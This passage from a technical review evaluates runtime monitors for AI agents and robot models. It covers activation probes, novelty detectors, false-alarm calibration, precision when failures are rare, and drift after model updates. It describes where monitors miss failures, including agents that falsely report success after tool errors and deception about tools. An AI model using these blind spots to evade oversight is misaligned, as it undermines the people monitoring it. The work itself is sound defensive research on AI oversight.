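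The other two settings used agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One was AgentDojo, the benchmark used in the earlier example of planted instructions. The other was ST-WebAgentBench, where agents operate customer-management software through a browser, and the probe predicted whether the task would fail. The table shows the probes that used activations alone.

| Setting | AUROC | Recall, 5% setting | Recall, 10% setting | Actual FPR, 10% setting |
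|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.94 | 50% | 65% | 2.0% |
| Refusals | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 0.80 | 5% | 53% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, average over tokens | 0.92 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The probe that missed all 38 positive AgentDojo cases at the 5% setting had the higher AUROC of the two tested there, at 0.92. AUROC here measures how well the probe ranked individual attempts, whereas recall and FPR are calculated per case, with ten attempts in each. A case counts as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts exceeds the threshold, so the threshold has to be higher than for single attempts. Gao measured the effect of this using a text-only monitor, which at the 5% setting caught 5 of 14 positive cases with one attempt per case, but 2 of 38 with ten.

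The thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate failed in a different way on AgentDojo. The last-token probe flagged 18.7% of harmless cases, and both the text-only monitor and a combination of the two flagged 20.0%. The calibration data had put an upper limit of 8.9% on the rate. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the last-token probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of a false alarm rate this high. The two sets used the same agent and benchmark but different user tasks. An operator who calibrates on this month's tasks could see the false alarm rate double next month, even without changing the model.

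On ST-WebAgentBench, the calibration data contained only 23 independent normal cases, fewer than the 29 needed to certify a false alarm rate of even 10%. Gao therefore set no threshold, and points out that counting the resulting lack of alarms as a 0% false alarm rate would be misleading. A benchmark can have many steps (2,237 in this test set) and still have too few tasks to set a threshold.

Other monitors have also raised no alarms at strict settings. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested monitors that read the text of agents' runs, with a nominal limit of 10% false alarms. In 25 of 48 experiments, the monitor raised no alarms. It sorted runs into a few risk levels, and so many successful runs reached the top level that flagging it would have exceeded the limit. On one benchmark, however, a version of the monitor had 84% recall with 8.8% false alarms. Distances between activations rarely tie, so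 a novelty detector is less likely to give many runs the same top score.

Gao's audit did not include novelty detectors, but the arithmetic also applies to them because it depends only on how the scores rank. Changes in the users' tasks may well cause more trouble for novelty detectors than for supervised probes, because a probe can be trained to ignore harmless variation, while a novelty score is meant to respond to anything unusual.

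### When most alarms are false

Even a reliable 1% false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks, of which 50 are bad, and the detector has a recall of 45% and an FPR of 1% per task. It flags about 22 bad tasks and about 100 of the 9,950 safe ones. The share of alarms that are correct, known as precision, is 18%. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula, in which π is the share of tasks that are bad:

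precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

Now suppose that 5% of the safe tasks are harmless but new, and that the detector flags nearly all of them.

| | No new kinds of task | 5% of safe tasks are new |
|---|---|---|
| Bad tasks flagged | 22 | 22 |
| Familiar safe tasks flagged | 100 | 95 |
| New safe tasks flagged | 0 | Nearly 500 |
| Precision | 18% | About 4% |

Reviewers would have to check five times as many alarms without finding any more bad tasks. Even with perfect recall, precision would still be only about 8%.

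The recall of 45% is close to the best average in Feng and colleagues' tests on chatbot conversations, but their monitors with novelty detectors caught under 9% of deception about tools. At 9% recall, the detector would flag four or five of the 50 bad tasks, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

Precision is much higher when failures are more common and the scores separate them well from normal decisions. Bista and colleagues simulated an inbox in which 2% of emails were unwanted. Their best classifier caught 99.5% of the unwanted emails and raised 58 false alarms per 10,000 emails, a precision of 78%. That classifier had learned from thousands of labelled examples of unwanted emails.

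Adding approved tasks to the reference set reduces future alarms if the new tasks are all of one kind, like the Swahili conversations. If the 500 tasks are each new in a different way, each approval may prevent few future alarms or none.

### Updates, new tools and particular groups of users

A threshold can also stop working because the model has changed. The Mahalanobis distance is especially sensitive to small shifts in many directions at once. For Gaussian activations with 3,600 dimensions, a threshold of about 3,800 on the squared distance, d², flags 1% of ordinary steps. If an update shifts every activation by a quarter of a standard deviation along each principal direction, the average d² rises from 3,600 to 3,825, and the same threshold flags about 60% of ordinary steps.

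Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how model updates affect supervised probes. Duan trained the probes on the activations of two open models, then changed the models and left the probes as they were. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, cut a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Lightweight fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43–54% of cases. Probes for personal information degraded most, with a median recall loss of 14 percentage points at a 5% FPR across all the updates. These figures hold the FPR fixed, so they don't show how many extra false alarms an old threshold would cause.

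Duan restored the damaged probes without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. Nobody appears to have tried it with a novelty detector, but there is a simpler option for an operator who has kept the text of accepted tasks and not just their activation vectors. The operator can run the text through the updated model, build a new reference set and set a new threshold. They would also need some new tasks, because the new model may act differently from the old one. Bista and colleagues recommend recalibrating on new normal cases after any change to the model or its prompt.

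New tools cause a similar problem, because no calibration task contains them. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) warns that a threshold calibrated in one environment can fail badly in another without any sign. Counting alarms gives some warning. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that completes 1,000 safe tasks a week should trigger about ten alarms, and 20 or more would happen by chance in fewer than one week in 200. But the count can't show whether the agent is failing more often or its users have started asking for something new, so reviewers have to look at the flagged tasks to find out.

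The false alarm rate can also be acceptable overall but very high for one group. If 1% of an agent's safe tasks come from customers who write in an unfamiliar language, a detector could interrupt all of their tasks and no other safe tasks, and still meet a 1% target. Conformal calibration doesn't prevent this because its guarantee covers all normal cases together. On AgentDojo, both false alarms from Gao's text-only monitor at the 5% setting occurred in tasks that used Slack, a workplace chat program. The false alarm rate was 14.3% for those tasks and 2.7% overall, though two alarms are too few to establish a pattern.

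An operator could set a separate threshold for each language, customer or tool. Each group would then need its own calibration data, with at least 299 independent normal tasks to certify a false alarm rate of 1%. The groups that get the most false alarms will often have the fewest recorded tasks. Raising the threshold for such a group would reduce interruptions, but the detector would also miss more of the failures that affect that group.

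## Why an unfamiliar situation is not the same as a likely failure

Even a well-calibrated alarm only indicates that a step is unusual, not that it is going wrong. Familiar and unusual steps both sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

| | The agent succeeds | The agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar situation | It adds a reminder to a list, as it has done hundreds of times | It sends an invoice to the wrong one of two customers called Smith |
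| Unfamiliar situation | It correctly answers its first customer who writes in Swahili | A tool that has always worked returns an error, and it reports success |

A novelty detector may flag a false report, but it may also flag a harmless reply because it is in Swahili, and it has no basis for flagging a misdirected invoice that looks routine. It makes good use of reviewers' time only if the steps it flags fail more often than the rest.

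Suppose a perfect detector flags every unfamiliar step and nothing else. If u is the share of steps that are unfamiliar, q the failure rate on those steps and r the failure rate on familiar ones, then

recall = uq / (uq + (1 − u)r).

The table applies this to 10,000 steps, of which 500 are unfamiliar, with a failure rate of 1% on the familiar ones.

| Failure rate on unfamiliar steps | Failures flagged | Failures missed | Recall |
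|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 10% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 50% | 250 | 95 | 72% |

If the agent fails equally often on familiar and unfamiliar steps, reviewing the alarms is no better than reviewing random steps. If it fails ten times as often on unfamiliar steps, the alarms are probably worth reviewing, but the detector still misses about two-thirds of all failures because far more steps are familiar. A real detector will do worse, because some unfamiliar situations produce ordinary activations.

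### Asking for help in a video game

Trinh and colleagues' coin experiment tested whether an agent can use novelty in its activations to decide when to ask for help. The agent was a small network that learned a game by trial and error, not a language model. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward, and the agent learned to run to the right. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes it from an ordinary loss of competence, in which an agent behaves more or less at random. An agent with the wrong goal still runs and jumps skilfully, so its behaviour and activations may show little sign of the problem.

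The agent played 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. At each step, a trigger determined whether the agent asked for help. When the agent asked, the expert agent chose the action for that step. Trinh and colleagues set each trigger's threshold from its scores on the training levels. They compared triggers at equal rates of asking, so that no trigger could appear better just because it made the agent ask more often.

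The first five triggers for asking for help were based on how uncertain the agent was about its next action. With each of them, the agent collected more coins than it did alone. However, it mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin.

They then tried Deep SVDD, which uses a trained network to map each input to a point and scores the input by that point's distance from a fixed centre. One version used images of the game and another used activations from the agent's second-to-last layer. The image version barely beat the uncertainty triggers, perhaps because the coin takes up very few pixels. The activation version did better, but only about as well as an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. Asking at random also clearly beat the uncertainty triggers.

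Without the random baseline, this experiment would have looked like a success for novelty detection. Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between the coin appearing in the middle of a level and the detector's requests for help. They suspect asking for help at random works because it spreads the expert's help over the whole level, so the expert often steers the agent towards the coin before the agent runs past it. Any test of an escalation rule should include random escalation at the same rate.

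To find out how much better a trigger could be, the researchers trained two more policies on the changed levels themselves, with the expert available, which a real operator could not do. One policy took the game's images as input and the other took only the agent's activations. Both did far better than any of the earlier triggers. The image policy requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The activation policy requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, and tended to do so near ledges, where the coin often was.

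Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations did not represent the coin. This is plausible because the agent never needed to recognise the coin to earn its reward. The evidence is indirect, though, because a policy can ignore information that its activations contain. Training a probe to predict the coin's position from the activations would be a more direct test. Ledges presumably appeared in the training levels too, so a novelty detector could not have identified them as good places to ask for help.

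If the activations don't encode a detail, no distance calculated from them can reveal it. A large language model represents much more of its input than this agent did, but it may represent some details only weakly. This might be one reason the monitors that Feng and colleagues tested on chat conversations caught so few false reports about tools.

Danesh and colleagues found similar problems in their 19 simulated environments. Asking for help at random, at a rate they tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated triggers in several of them. Triggers based on the agent's uncertainty beat Deep SVDD in ten. When they trained policies under the test conditions, those that saw the raw surroundings did better in 15 environments than those that saw only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. They suggest that an agent trained only to work alone does not develop easily readable signs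 of when it needs help. But they ran Deep SVDD with its default settings, so tuning it might have improved its results somewhat.

Another option is to check whether the activations lack features the model normally relies on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes this for aircraft. Its monitor would discard a prediction if those features were missing, even if the camera image looked valid and the model was confident. This check would not have helped with the coin, because the agent had never relied on the coin.

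### What distance in activation space measures

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is much more general. A distance-based detector measures how far an input's activations are from those seen in training. But the operator wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution, and training does not reward a model for learning features that would settle this unless they also help with its task.

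In one experiment, an image classifier learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance distinguished them from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because the features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks are mostly ones that dogs share. Dogs are unfamiliar, and the classifier gets every one wrong because it has no label for them, but the detector still misses most of them.

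Li, Lu and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from labelled activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They used it to estimate how much of the problem comes from the activations and how much from the distance. They tested it with four models that recognise 1,000 kinds of object and three collections of unfamiliar images. On the harder collections, even the oracle confused some familiar and unfamiliar images. The researchers call this part of the error irreducible for any method that uses those activations, but that is slightly too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate images that a linear one can't.

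The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, largely because it included irrelevant directions. Li, Lu and colleagues recalculated it using only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions of variation, choosing whichever number worked best for each collection. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the number that worked best for one collection made detection worse on the others, so an operator would need examples of the failures to choose it. The relative Mahalanobis distance, designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions, brought little or no benefit with two of the four models.

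### Do larger models solve the problem?

A large model trained on varied data can learn far more features than a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks, but this only partly solves the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues tested twelve models, the largest trained on internet-scale image data. Larger models did better, but on a hard dataset even the largest left the oracle with more than 5% error. The best of six standard detectors still performed well below the oracle, and keeping only the relevant directions would have closed much of that gap. Larger models may also make the choice of detector matter less, as in Barkley and colleagues' comparison, but all the detectors can still share the same weakness.

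A language model's activations can contain the information needed to tell two kinds of text apart even when a novelty score ranks them in the wrong order. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) used nine numbers per text to summarise how a small model's activations changed from layer to layer. A classifier trained on labelled examples used these numbers to distinguish hateful tweets from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.64. A Mahalanobis distance from ordinary tweets, calculated from the same numbers, had an AUROC of 0.44. This is below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means that hateful tweets tended to be scored as more normal than ordinary ones.

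The explanation is that distance depends on how spread out a group is as well as where its centre lies. If a group of vectors has mean ν and covariance C, and the reference set has mean μ and covariance Σ, the group's average squared distance is

average d² = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹C).

The first term measures how far the group's centre is from the reference mean, and the second measures its spread. Suppose ordinary texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, while hateful texts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average squared distance from 0 is 1 for the ordinary texts and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the hateful ones. In Saghir's data, the hateful tweets' centre was farther from the reference mean, but many of the tweets had small distances because they were so similar to one another.

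An agent's failures could be similarly uniform. If it responds to every kind of tool error with much the same cheerful confirmation, the activations for these false reports may be closer together than those for its honest replies.

The reversal also occurred with ironic tweets, but it is not a general rule. Distances ranked spam and jailbreak attempts in the right direction, and ten earlier tests produced no other clear reversals. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and nine summary numbers contain much less information than a full activation vector. The texts were also undesirable inputs, not mistakes by the model.

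Saghir also found that one detector had mostly been detecting message length. Its AUROC for spam fell from 0.92 to 0.53 when the comparison included only spam and ordinary messages of similar length. An agent's prompt grows as it works, so a novelty score could partly measure how long a task has been running. Operators can check for this by comparing scores from similar points in different tasks.

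### Detecting novelty and detecting errors

A detector that recognises every unfamiliar input can still be poor at detecting errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. They argue that a safety monitor should flag inputs outside this scope, whether or not those inputs resemble the training data.

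Even in simple cases, a model can be likely to handle an unfamiliar input correctly. In one experiment, an image classifier was right about 94% of the time on ordinary test images and 80% of the time when their brightness was doubled. If a detector flagged all the brighter images as unfamiliar, four out of five of those alarms would be for images the classifier had labelled correctly. At four times the brightness, accuracy fell to 38%, so most alarms would identify errors. The definition of "out-of-distribution" doesn't specify where between these levels the boundary should lie.

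Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They didn't need to build one, because they knew which test images were unfamiliar. They ran 54 experiments with two types of network and three kinds of unfamiliar image: new categories, altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated) and images manipulated to fool the network. The errors that the perfect detector missed were all on familiar images. In the experiments with new categories, it missed a median of more than 7% of the errors, and it missed more with the other two kinds.

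Every alarm on an image from a new category is correct, because the classifier has no right answer available. Many alarms on altered and manipulated images were false, because the classifier still labeled those images correctly. Agents are more like the classifier with altered images, since they can often complete a kind of task that their developers never recorded.

The researchers also compared six real detectors and found that those best at recognising unfamiliar images were not always the best at catching errors. Most published AUROCs for novelty detectors measure the first ability, so they are a poor guide for operators choosing a detector. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) discusses this work and describes novelty as "at best, a rough proxy" for a model's errors.

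Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, measured both abilities on medical images. They trained diagnostic classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without written annotations. The unfamiliar test images contained rulers or annotations. The table gives AUROCs for one type of network. "Confidence" is the highest probability the classifier gives to any diagnosis.

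| Images | Score | Detecting the ruler or annotation | Detecting a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Skin | Confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Breast | Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Breast | Confidence | 0.56 | 0.66 |

On breast scans, the Mahalanobis distance detected annotations fairly well but was almost useless for finding wrong diagnoses. When Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded the images with the largest distances, diagnoses on the remaining images were sometimes less accurate than on the full set.

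Confidence was better at finding errors, but it let through some diagnoses that were correct only while an irrelevant mark was in the image. The researchers found these by editing the rulers and annotations out of all 478 images that had them and checking whether the diagnosis changed. Such diagnoses made up a larger share of the unfamiliar images that passed the confidence check. An agent can also get the right result for a bad reason, for example by guessing a file name that happens to exist, and a monitor judged only on outcomes would score well for letting this through. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of score, although this means discarding more predictions.

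Newer image classifiers show the same gap between novelty and errors, but its size varies greatly. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested how well different scores predict errors on corrupted photographs, drawings and other difficult images. The table gives the average AUROC over 77 test sets.

| Classifier | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
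| ViT-B/16 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

With the first classifier, images that were unusual by Mahalanobis distance were slightly less likely to be misclassified. With the other two, the distance predicted errors reasonably well, but confidence predicted them better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) had already found that no common method consistently beat this simple measure of confidence.

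Shin and Kim did find a form of novelty that adds something to confidence. They first remove the main directions of variation, which mostly separate the categories and so add little to confidence. They then use what remains to measure how far an image is from correctly classified training images of the category the model chose. Combining this distance with confidence matched or improved the AUROC in 379 of 385 tests, though the gains were small. The largest average improvement among the three classifiers in the table was from 0.832 to 0.841. They acknowledge that the method can't detect an error if the image looks like a typical member of the wrong category.

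The closest equivalent for an agent would be to compare each step with successful steps in which it took the same action. Confidence is harder to adapt, because an agent writes many tokens per step and the probability it assigns to its wording differs from the probability that its action is right.

Some evidence from language models is more encouraging. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts novelty-detection methods to find wrong answers on reasoning tasks. Its scores use the model's internal activations along with the prompt and the answer, and outperformed a range of other methods across several types and sizes of model. So novelty can correlate with error in language models, at least when the detector scores an answer the model has already written.

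### Failures in familiar situations

Some failures have nothing to do with an unusual setting. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) examined a robot model that sometimes carried out actions its instructions had forbidden. A detector based on how uncertain the model was about its movements flagged only 21% of these runs. The robot may move normally while doing the wrong thing, so a monitor has to take account of the instruction. A monitor that read the robot's goal from its activations flagged all 95 forbidden runs, but it also flagged all 25 runs in which the instruction contained a prohibition and the robot had merely stalled, which was no better than a rule that looks for the word "not".

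Agents also fail at random on tasks they can do. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 language models attempted 108 office and software tasks, usually three times each. In 22.5% of the model–task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. It succeeded every time in 12.5% of pairs and failed every time in 65%. The best model completed only 38.6% of the tasks, and much stronger models have come out since, so these proportions have probably changed.

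In the mixed cases, each run used the same model, instructions and tools. The outcomes differed because of sampling, the random element in how a model chooses each token. Two runs have identical activations and novelty scores until they produce a different token or receive a different tool result, so a detector that reads activations at the start of a task cannot predict which of the two will fail.

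Lee looked for differences later on. For each task, he listed the "canonical" tools, meaning those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. He then compared the set of tools in each run, T, with the canonical set, C, using

adherence = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|.

If the canonical tools are search, read, write and send, and a run uses search, read, delete and send, the two sets share three of the five distinct tools, so adherence is 0.6. The order of the calls and how often each tool appears don't affect adherence.

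Successful runs had higher adherence than failed runs by the same model on the same task, by 0.06 on average. Lee estimates that this difference is associated with a 5-point higher chance of success. But among cases where a model both succeeded and failed at the same task, the successful runs had higher adherence only about 60% of the time. The difference remained after he controlled for run length and after he excluded tools obviously connected to the task, such as a calendar tool for a calendar task.

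This is a behavioural form of novelty because it measures how far an agent has departed from what usually works. It supports a link between unusual steps and failure, provided "unusual" means different from successful attempts at the same task. It does not show whether the same departures would appear in activations.

Successful and failed runs showed no clear difference in adherence through the first half of a run, and only a small one at the three-quarter mark, so adherence gives little early warning of failure. A tool call outside the canonical set raised the chance that the next call would also be outside it by 23 percentage points, from a baseline of 18%. Lee interprets this as gradual drift rather than one decisive early mistake.

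Lee proposes checking each run at the three-quarter mark and restarting the third that have followed the canonical path least closely. He estimates that this would raise the success rate of those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%. He calculated this without running a trial, and assumed that restarted runs would follow the path as closely as successful ones. He acknowledges that something unobserved could have caused both the unusual calls and the failures. If a tool broke halfway through a run, for example, a restart might run into the same problem.

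An operator could send the low-adherence runs to a reviewer instead of restarting them. The operator would need a few successful runs of each task, which is practical for routine work but not for one-off requests. Some tasks have two good solutions that use different tools, so a reviewer would get alarms about runs that were going well. By the three-quarter mark, an agent may already have sent an email or deleted files.

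## Novelty scores compared with predictors trained on failures

Instead of measuring novelty, an operator who has recorded some failures can train a supervised probe on them to predict others. The most direct comparisons come from robots that run vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the next few movements. A simulator can check automatically whether the robot finished its task, so researchers can easily collect hundreds of labelled failures. They can also read the model's activations at every step, as an operator would with an office or coding agent. The failures are mistakes of competence, such as dropping a pot, rather than misaligned behaviour.

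### A failure detector for many tasks

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from both successful and failed runs:

1. Run the robot on several tasks and label each whole run as a success or a failure.
2. At each step t, read the last layer's activations, just before the model turns them into movements, and combine them into one vector, e_t.
3. Train a small network g to give high values on steps from failed runs and low values on steps from successful ones.
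4. During a new run, squeeze each output into the range from 0 to 1 with a function σ, and keep a running total.
5. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold for that step, which comes from successful runs.

The score at step t is therefore

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

A second version replaces the running total with an LSTM, a type of network that keeps a memory of earlier steps.

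The researchers tested three models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks, and a version of one of those models in another simulator, SimplerEnv. They kept some tasks out of the detector's training as unseen tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over these four settings, calculated per run.

| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
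| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| LogpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| *SAFE*, LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| *SAFE*, running total | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of a second network with random weights, and uses the copying error as a novelty score. LogpZO trains a flow model to turn activation vectors into random noise, and scores a new vector by the size of the resulting noise.

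On seen tasks, the trained detectors were hardly better than nearest neighbours. On unseen tasks, the running total scored 0.04 higher than nearest neighbours. Most of this lead came from SimplerEnv, where the difference was 0.135 and each robot had only one unseen task. In the three LIBERO-10 settings, the lead averaged about 0.01. With one model, π0, the Mahalanobis distance slightly outperformed both trained detectors on unseen tasks.

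However, the distances in this table are not pure novelty scores, because they also use the failed runs:

score = d(e_t, successful runs) − d(e_t, failed runs).

The two learned scores also subtract distance from the failed runs from distance from the successful ones, using a pair of models, one for each group. Suppose an ordinary step lies 1 away from the successful runs and 4 away from the failed ones, so it scores −3. A familiar kind of mistake lies 6 from the successes and 1 from the failures, so it scores 5. A new kind of mistake lies 10 from the successes and 12 from the failures. It is the most novel of the three, but it scores −2, almost as low as the ordinary step. Harmless steps in a new task may also lie far from both groups, so the subtraction can prevent false alarms there. But it gives up the main advantage of novelty detection, the chance to catch a failure unlike any on record.

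### A novelty score without failure data

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) computes a novelty score using only the demonstrations on which developers fine-tuned the robot's model. The model plans a short sequence of movements at a time and has one activation vector for each movement. *VLA-FAIL* fits a separate Gaussian to the activation vectors at each position in the sequence and uses the largest squared Mahalanobis distance as the score.

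These models generate movements from random noise, so their activations can differ even when the robot sees the same scene twice. Seligmann and colleagues remove this variation by using the same noise every time they compute the score.

The scores here are areas under the precision–recall curve, which average precision over all levels of recall. A detector that guesses at random would score about the share of runs that fail, so these scores are not comparable with AUROCs. On a kitchen task with one model, a single Gaussian for all positions scored 0.67, while separate Gaussians for each position scored 1.00. The noise also affected the scores. On a second model, random network distillation averaged 0.73 with fixed noise, and 0.49 with random noise and activations from every stage of the calculation.

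The choice of detector made much less difference. The table gives averages over six tasks on real robots, using the same carefully prepared activations.

| Detector | X-VLA | π0.5 | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 70 minutes |
| Random network distillation | 0.92 | 0.73 | 153 minutes |
| LogpZO | 0.90 | 0.76 | 183 minutes |

Seligmann and colleagues recommend the Mahalanobis distance as a default because it is simpler than the other novelty scores they compared and performs about as well. Their comparison didn't include a detector trained on failures, so the recommendation applies only to choosing among novelty scores.

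Their full system also raises an alarm when the robot's successive plans contradict each other. In simulated tasks with altered scenes, this check alone averaged 0.96 and 0.75 on the two models, compared with 0.87 and 0.64 for the Mahalanobis distance. The distance tended to give earlier warnings, however. The researchers warn that the system can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions. An office agent that confidently but falsely reports success would be a similar case.

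### Why the comparisons disagree

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer advantage for trained detectors. They argue that labelling every step of a failed run as a failure gives the detector misleading training data, because the robot may have done everything right until the last few steps. They train their detector to score the highest-scoring step of a failed run above the highest-scoring step of a successful one, and to keep its scores higher after their sharpest rise than before it. Both goals need only a label for the whole run.

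Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so random guessing scores 0.5. They set thresholds to give false alarm rates of 15–25% per run and averaged the results.

| Detector | OpenVLA, seen | OpenVLA, unseen | π0, seen | π0, unseen | π0.5, seen | π0.5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
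| Nearest neighbours | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| *SAFE*, running total | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Park and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The first two models ran LIBERO-10 tasks, and the third ran tasks from another benchmark, VLABench. The two distances again used data from failed runs.

For π0 on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, the Mahalanobis distance performed as well as the running total in the earlier study but much worse in this one. Part of the reason may be that the studies used different measures. If a new task raises every run's score by the same amount, the AUROC on that task's runs doesn't change, because their ranking is the same. But if the increase is large enough, a threshold set on the old tasks will flag every run, including the successes, and the balanced accuracy will be 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the better guide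 for an operator because it reflects this problem.

How a detector learns from failures can matter as much as whether it does. When Park and colleagues trained their own detector by labelling every step of each failed run as a failure, its balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points on both LIBERO-10 models. On the unseen VLABench tasks, nearest neighbours outperformed both versions of the *SAFE* detector, and the LSTM version scored only 0.48.

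Podolinsky and colleagues had a vision-language model mark the moment of each failure on video, and counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came at or before that moment. Their score is the percentage of failures caught, averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 40% per run. A detector that flagged runs at random in their first step would score 20, and a perfect one would score 100. The table shows results for the robot model GR00T, with three ways of choosing the unseen tasks.

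| Unseen tasks | Mahalanobis, seen | Mahalanobis, unseen | Probe, seen | Probe, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | 69.6 | 30.6 | 67.9 | 40.2 |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 64.4 | 22.3 | 67.0 | 47.0 |
| A whole skill, such as stacking | 71.2 | 15.9 | 67.8 | 39.0 |

The Mahalanobis distance did about as well as the probe on seen tasks. On a new skill, it did no better than random flagging, even though it too used failed runs. The probe also did much worse on the new skill, but it stayed well above chance. Podolinsky and colleagues trained the probe only on the steps before each failure, so that it would learn what precedes a mistake rather than what follows it.

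These studies' results may differ partly because they tested different kinds of tasks. Seligmann and colleagues tested robots on tasks for which they had demonstrations, while the other three studies also used tasks that the detectors had never encountered. A new task changes the activations whether or not the robot is succeeding, so the distance from earlier tasks may mostly measure the change of task. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore a more reasonable default for an agent that does the same few jobs every day than for one that does whatever its users ask.

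### High AUROCs and frequent warnings

Unfamiliar conditions also differ in how much harm they do. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, altered the camera images that a robot model received while it attempted five LIBERO-10 tasks, with 100 runs per condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%, but all 100 runs with changed colours succeeded. A novelty detector that responded to the colours would have interrupted only successful runs. The colour result is odd, though, because the robot failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images, so the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way.

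Mahato and Ren then trained a probe to recognise roughly the last 15 steps before a failure, using runs with the black rectangle. Within failed runs of this kind, the probe distinguished those steps from the others with an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.496 for a measure of how much the robot's chosen movements varied when the image changed slightly. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.689.

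They set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of steps with unaltered images exceeded. The probe then gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run with unaltered images. Some of these may have been correct, since many such runs failed, but a reviewer would still be interrupted several times in a typical run. Gao's audit also found that good rankings did not guarantee useful alarms in language-model agents.

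The AUROC of 0.972 is also probably too optimistic. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have learned to recognise particular scenes. The test also mostly compares steps just before a failure with earlier steps, so any measure that rises steadily during a run would do fairly well. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may be responding to progress through the task or to poor image quality. They say their results show that the steps can be separated in hindsight, not that failures can be predicted in new runs.

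### Predicting an agent's failure from its first action

Probes can predict failure in language-model agents early in a run. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that craft items in the text game TextCraft or buy products on the simulated website WebShop. They used three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and recorded 800 runs for each combination of model and environment. For each of the first six rounds, they trained a probe on the agent's activations at the last token of its action.

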